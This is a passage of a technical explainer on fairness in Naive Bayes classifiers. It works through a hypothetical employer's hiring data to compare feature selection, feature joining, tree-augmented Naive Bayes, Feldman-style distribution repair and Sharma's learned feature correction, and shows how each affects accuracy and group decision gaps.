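People were removing correlated features from Naive Bayes long before fairness research began. Langley and Sage mention a 1961 study of congenital heart disease in which researchers removed such features by hand. Their selective Bayesian classifier automates the choice. It starts with no features, so it predicts the most common class for everyone. At each step, it tries adding each unused feature, measures accuracy on the training data, and keeps the feature that gives the highest accuracy. It stops when every addition would lower accuracy.

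With plenty of data, the employer's search would choose the test first, because the test alone is 75% accurate and any single proxy is 58% accurate. It would then add three proxies, because they change no decisions. A fourth would lower accuracy to 65%, so the search would stop at three, with a gap of 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5. Langley and Sage also considered a stricter rule that accepts only features that improve accuracy, but their early experiments favoured the lenient one. For the employer, the stricter rule would keep only the test, and the gap would also be 0.10 at a threshold of 0.7.

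Langley and Sage rejected backward search, which starts with all features and deletes them one at a time, because deleting one of several correlated features may not help while the others remain. This happens in the employer's data, where deleting one of five proxies lowers accuracy from 66% to 65% and deleting the test lowers it to 60%. A backward search would therefore stop immediately and leave the gap at 0.63.

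In experiments on six datasets, the forward search made Naive Bayes more accurate on the three where a decision tree had beaten it (congressional votes, mushrooms and chess endgames) and did not reduce accuracy on the other three. These experiments did not measure gaps between groups, and selecting features for accuracy can widen a gap. For example, if the employer has the five proxies but no test, the search keeps all five because each addition maintains or improves accuracy. Accuracy rises from 58% with one proxy to 60% with five, and the decision gap rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

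### Joining features

Merging keeps the features but stops the model from treating them as independent. *Comparing Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2013) describes an early method by Kononenko that divides the features into groups and assumes independence only between features in different groups. A merged feature has one value for each combination of the original values, so address and school become one feature with four values. For a northerner who went to Eastfield, the merged feature gives the correct likelihood ratio of 1.48 instead of 1.91.

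Joining all five proxies would give the employer correct probabilities and a gap of 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5. But the joined feature has 32 values, and 20 of them would each apply to only about four of the 1,000 past employees. If all four happened to have good ratings, the likelihood ratio would be 5 even with Laplace smoothing, enough to outweigh a failed test. The majority vote avoids this problem because it has only two values.

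Pazzani's *Searching for Dependencies* describes an automated search for which features to join. The search starts with all features and at each step either deletes one or joins two. It evaluates each change by predicting every training case with a model trained on the other cases. For the employer, every deletion lowers accuracy, and joining any two features leaves it at 66%. A search that required an improvement at each step would therefore stop before making any change, although joining three of the proxies would reduce the gap to 0.10.

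Joining features can also increase leakage. In the earlier example of two plants and two shifts, Naive Bayes had no decision gap because neither feature affected its predictions. A joined feature for plant and shift identifies the group exactly. It raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, so a search that maximizes accuracy would select it, and the decision gap would rise from 0 to 1.

### Tree-augmented Naive Bayes

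Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997), in *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed tree-augmented Naive Bayes (TAN), in which each feature may depend on the outcome and on one other feature, called its parent. One feature, the root, has no parent. The likelihood becomes

P(x1, …, xn | y) = P(xroot | y) × product over the other features of P(xj | y, value of xj's parent)

They illustrate the benefit with medical data. An unusual glucose level may be unsurprising in a patient whose insulin level is also unusual. Naive Bayes lowers the probability of the diagnosis separately for each unusual value, while TAN takes the insulin level into account when it calculates how likely the glucose level is.

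To choose the parents, TAN measures how much each pair of features reveal about each other within the outcome classes:

I(Xi; Xj | Y) = Σ P(xi, xj, y) × log [P(xi, xj | y) / (P(xi | y) × P(xj | y))]

It then connects all the features in a tree with the largest total of these values, chooses a root, and points every link away from it. Friedman and colleagues prove that no other tree of this kind fits the training data better.

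For an employee with all five proxies typical of group 1, TAN multiplies the odds of a good rating by 1.38 for the root proxy and by 1.08 for each of the other four. The combined factor is 1.85, compared with 5.02 in Naive Bayes and a correct value of 1.50. The five proxies cannot outweigh the test, whichever tree TAN builds, and the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.10. Some double counting remains because all five proxies are related, but each can have only one other proxy as a parent. With twelve proxies that all agree, the combined factor would exceed 3 and outweigh the test.

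More parents would reduce the remaining error. *Context-Specific Refinements of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2024) describes models in which each feature can have up to k other features as parents, with Naive Bayes as k = 0 and TAN as k = 1. With k = 4, the employer's model would be exact, but one of the proxies would need 32 separate probabilities. Even one parent can be too many for a small dataset. On a lymph disease dataset, Friedman and colleagues' TAN was 66.9% accurate, compared with 79.7% for Naive Bayes. Smoothing TAN's probabilities towards each feature's overall frequencies raised its accuracy to 85.0%.

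Across 25 datasets, smoothed TAN was generally more accurate than Naive Bayes and competitive with the selective classifier and C4.5. Friedman and colleagues did not measure gaps between groups, and there appears to be no published test of how TAN or joined features affect them. Either method could widen or narrow these gaps. In the two-plant example, TAN would link plant and shift, recover the group and create the same gap of 1 as the joined feature.

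If the employer added group membership to the data, TAN would make group membership the parent of every proxy, because each proxy is more closely related to the group than to any other proxy. The proxies would then have the same likelihoods as in the two-model method, and the employer would again need to know each applicant's group.

### Repairing each feature's distribution

Feldman and colleagues keep the features but change their values, so that each feature has the same distribution in every group. Their repair finds a person's rank within their own group and replaces the value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. In their invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both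 receive 625. The order within each group stays the same. A partial repair moves each value only part of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With a linear SVM, full repair lowered the average of the accuracies on favourable and unfavourable cases from about 74% to 72% on Adult, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on the German credit data. The Adult result may understate how much accuracy is lost by dealing with proxies. Feldman and colleagues deleted unordered categorical attributes beforehand because the method only works on values with a natural order. The deleted attributes must have included relationship, the strongest proxy for sex in those data.

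The employer can apply the repair to yes/no features by coding them as 1 and 0 and breaking ties in rank at random. Repaired address is then 0 for the lowest tenth of each group, 1 for the highest tenth and 0.5 for everyone else. It no longer helps to predict ratings, because address predicted them only through its link with group. If the employer repairs all five proxies but not the test, the gap is 0.10 at both thresholds. Repairing the test as well would reduce the gap to zero at a threshold of 0.5, but it would lower accuracy from 75% to about 72% because some people who passed would become indistinguishable from some who failed.

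Repairing one feature at a time works here because the employer's proxies are independent of one another within each group. Once each proxy has the same distribution in both groups, so do all their combinations. Plant and shift are not independent within each group. Each already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, but together they still reveal the group. Feldman and colleagues' proof that the repair hides the group covers only a single feature. They tested the repair on several features with logistic regression, a linear SVM and Gaussian Naive Bayes, but all three models add up one term per feature, so they would miss a pattern like the one in plant and shift.

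The repair removes some combinations of features that reveal group membership. In the military service example, age at graduation minus course length was 18 for women and 19 for men. The repair adds half a year to women's ages and subtracts half a year from men's, so the difference becomes 18.5 for everyone.

The employer has to know an applicant's group to find their rank within it, so the repair faces the same legal objection as separate thresholds. Choi and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes on fully repaired data and found it less accurate than their δ-fair model, though this comparison did not include decision gaps.

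### A correction learned from the other features

Sharma wants to keep part of a proxy's value without using the group at decision time. A lender could, for example, cap length of credit history so that very long histories no longer reveal an applicant's age. Sharma's method learns a more general correction from the applicant's other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

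The function g is a small neural network or a set of boosted trees. Training minimises the square of a smoothed version of the largest share that the group reaches in any part of the feature's range, plus a penalty on the size of the corrections. A smaller penalty allows larger corrections.

Sharma tested the method on Californian census data from 2018, where the lowest levels of schooling were a proxy for "some other race" at B = 3. The table shows results for the neural network. The last column is the improvement in AUC over deleting education, when predicting an income above $50,000.

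| Version of education | Largest group share | AUC gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Corrected, penalty 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Corrected, penalty 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Corrected, penalty 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added (σ = 2) | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Deleted | 0.114 | 0 |

The corrected versions keep between 51% and 89% of the improvement, while adding enough random noise to substantially reduce the group share removes all of it. These differences are small, however, because education adds only about 0.01 to the AUC when the other features are available. Education was also only just above the threshold of 0.28, so a slight correction was enough to pass the test.

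Like Sharma's test, the correction does not deal with combinations of features. In fact, it removes no information from the data as a whole, because it depends only on features that the model also receives. A sufficiently flexible model could calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. If g were a weighted sum, logistic regression could do this exactly and make the same predictions as before. This may partly explain why the adjusted feature remains useful. Feldman and colleagues' repair is harder to undo because it depends on the person's group, which the model does not receive.

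Because Naive Bayes weighs each feature separately, it could not undo the correction. Adjustment might therefore affect its decisions more than those of other models. Sharma measured group shares and AUC but not decision gaps, and the simulations used boosted trees for prediction.

The method would not help the employer at B = 19. Each of the five proxies has a value that is nine times as common in one group as in the other, so none would fail Sharma's test. The employer would adjust none of them, and the gap would stay at 0.63.
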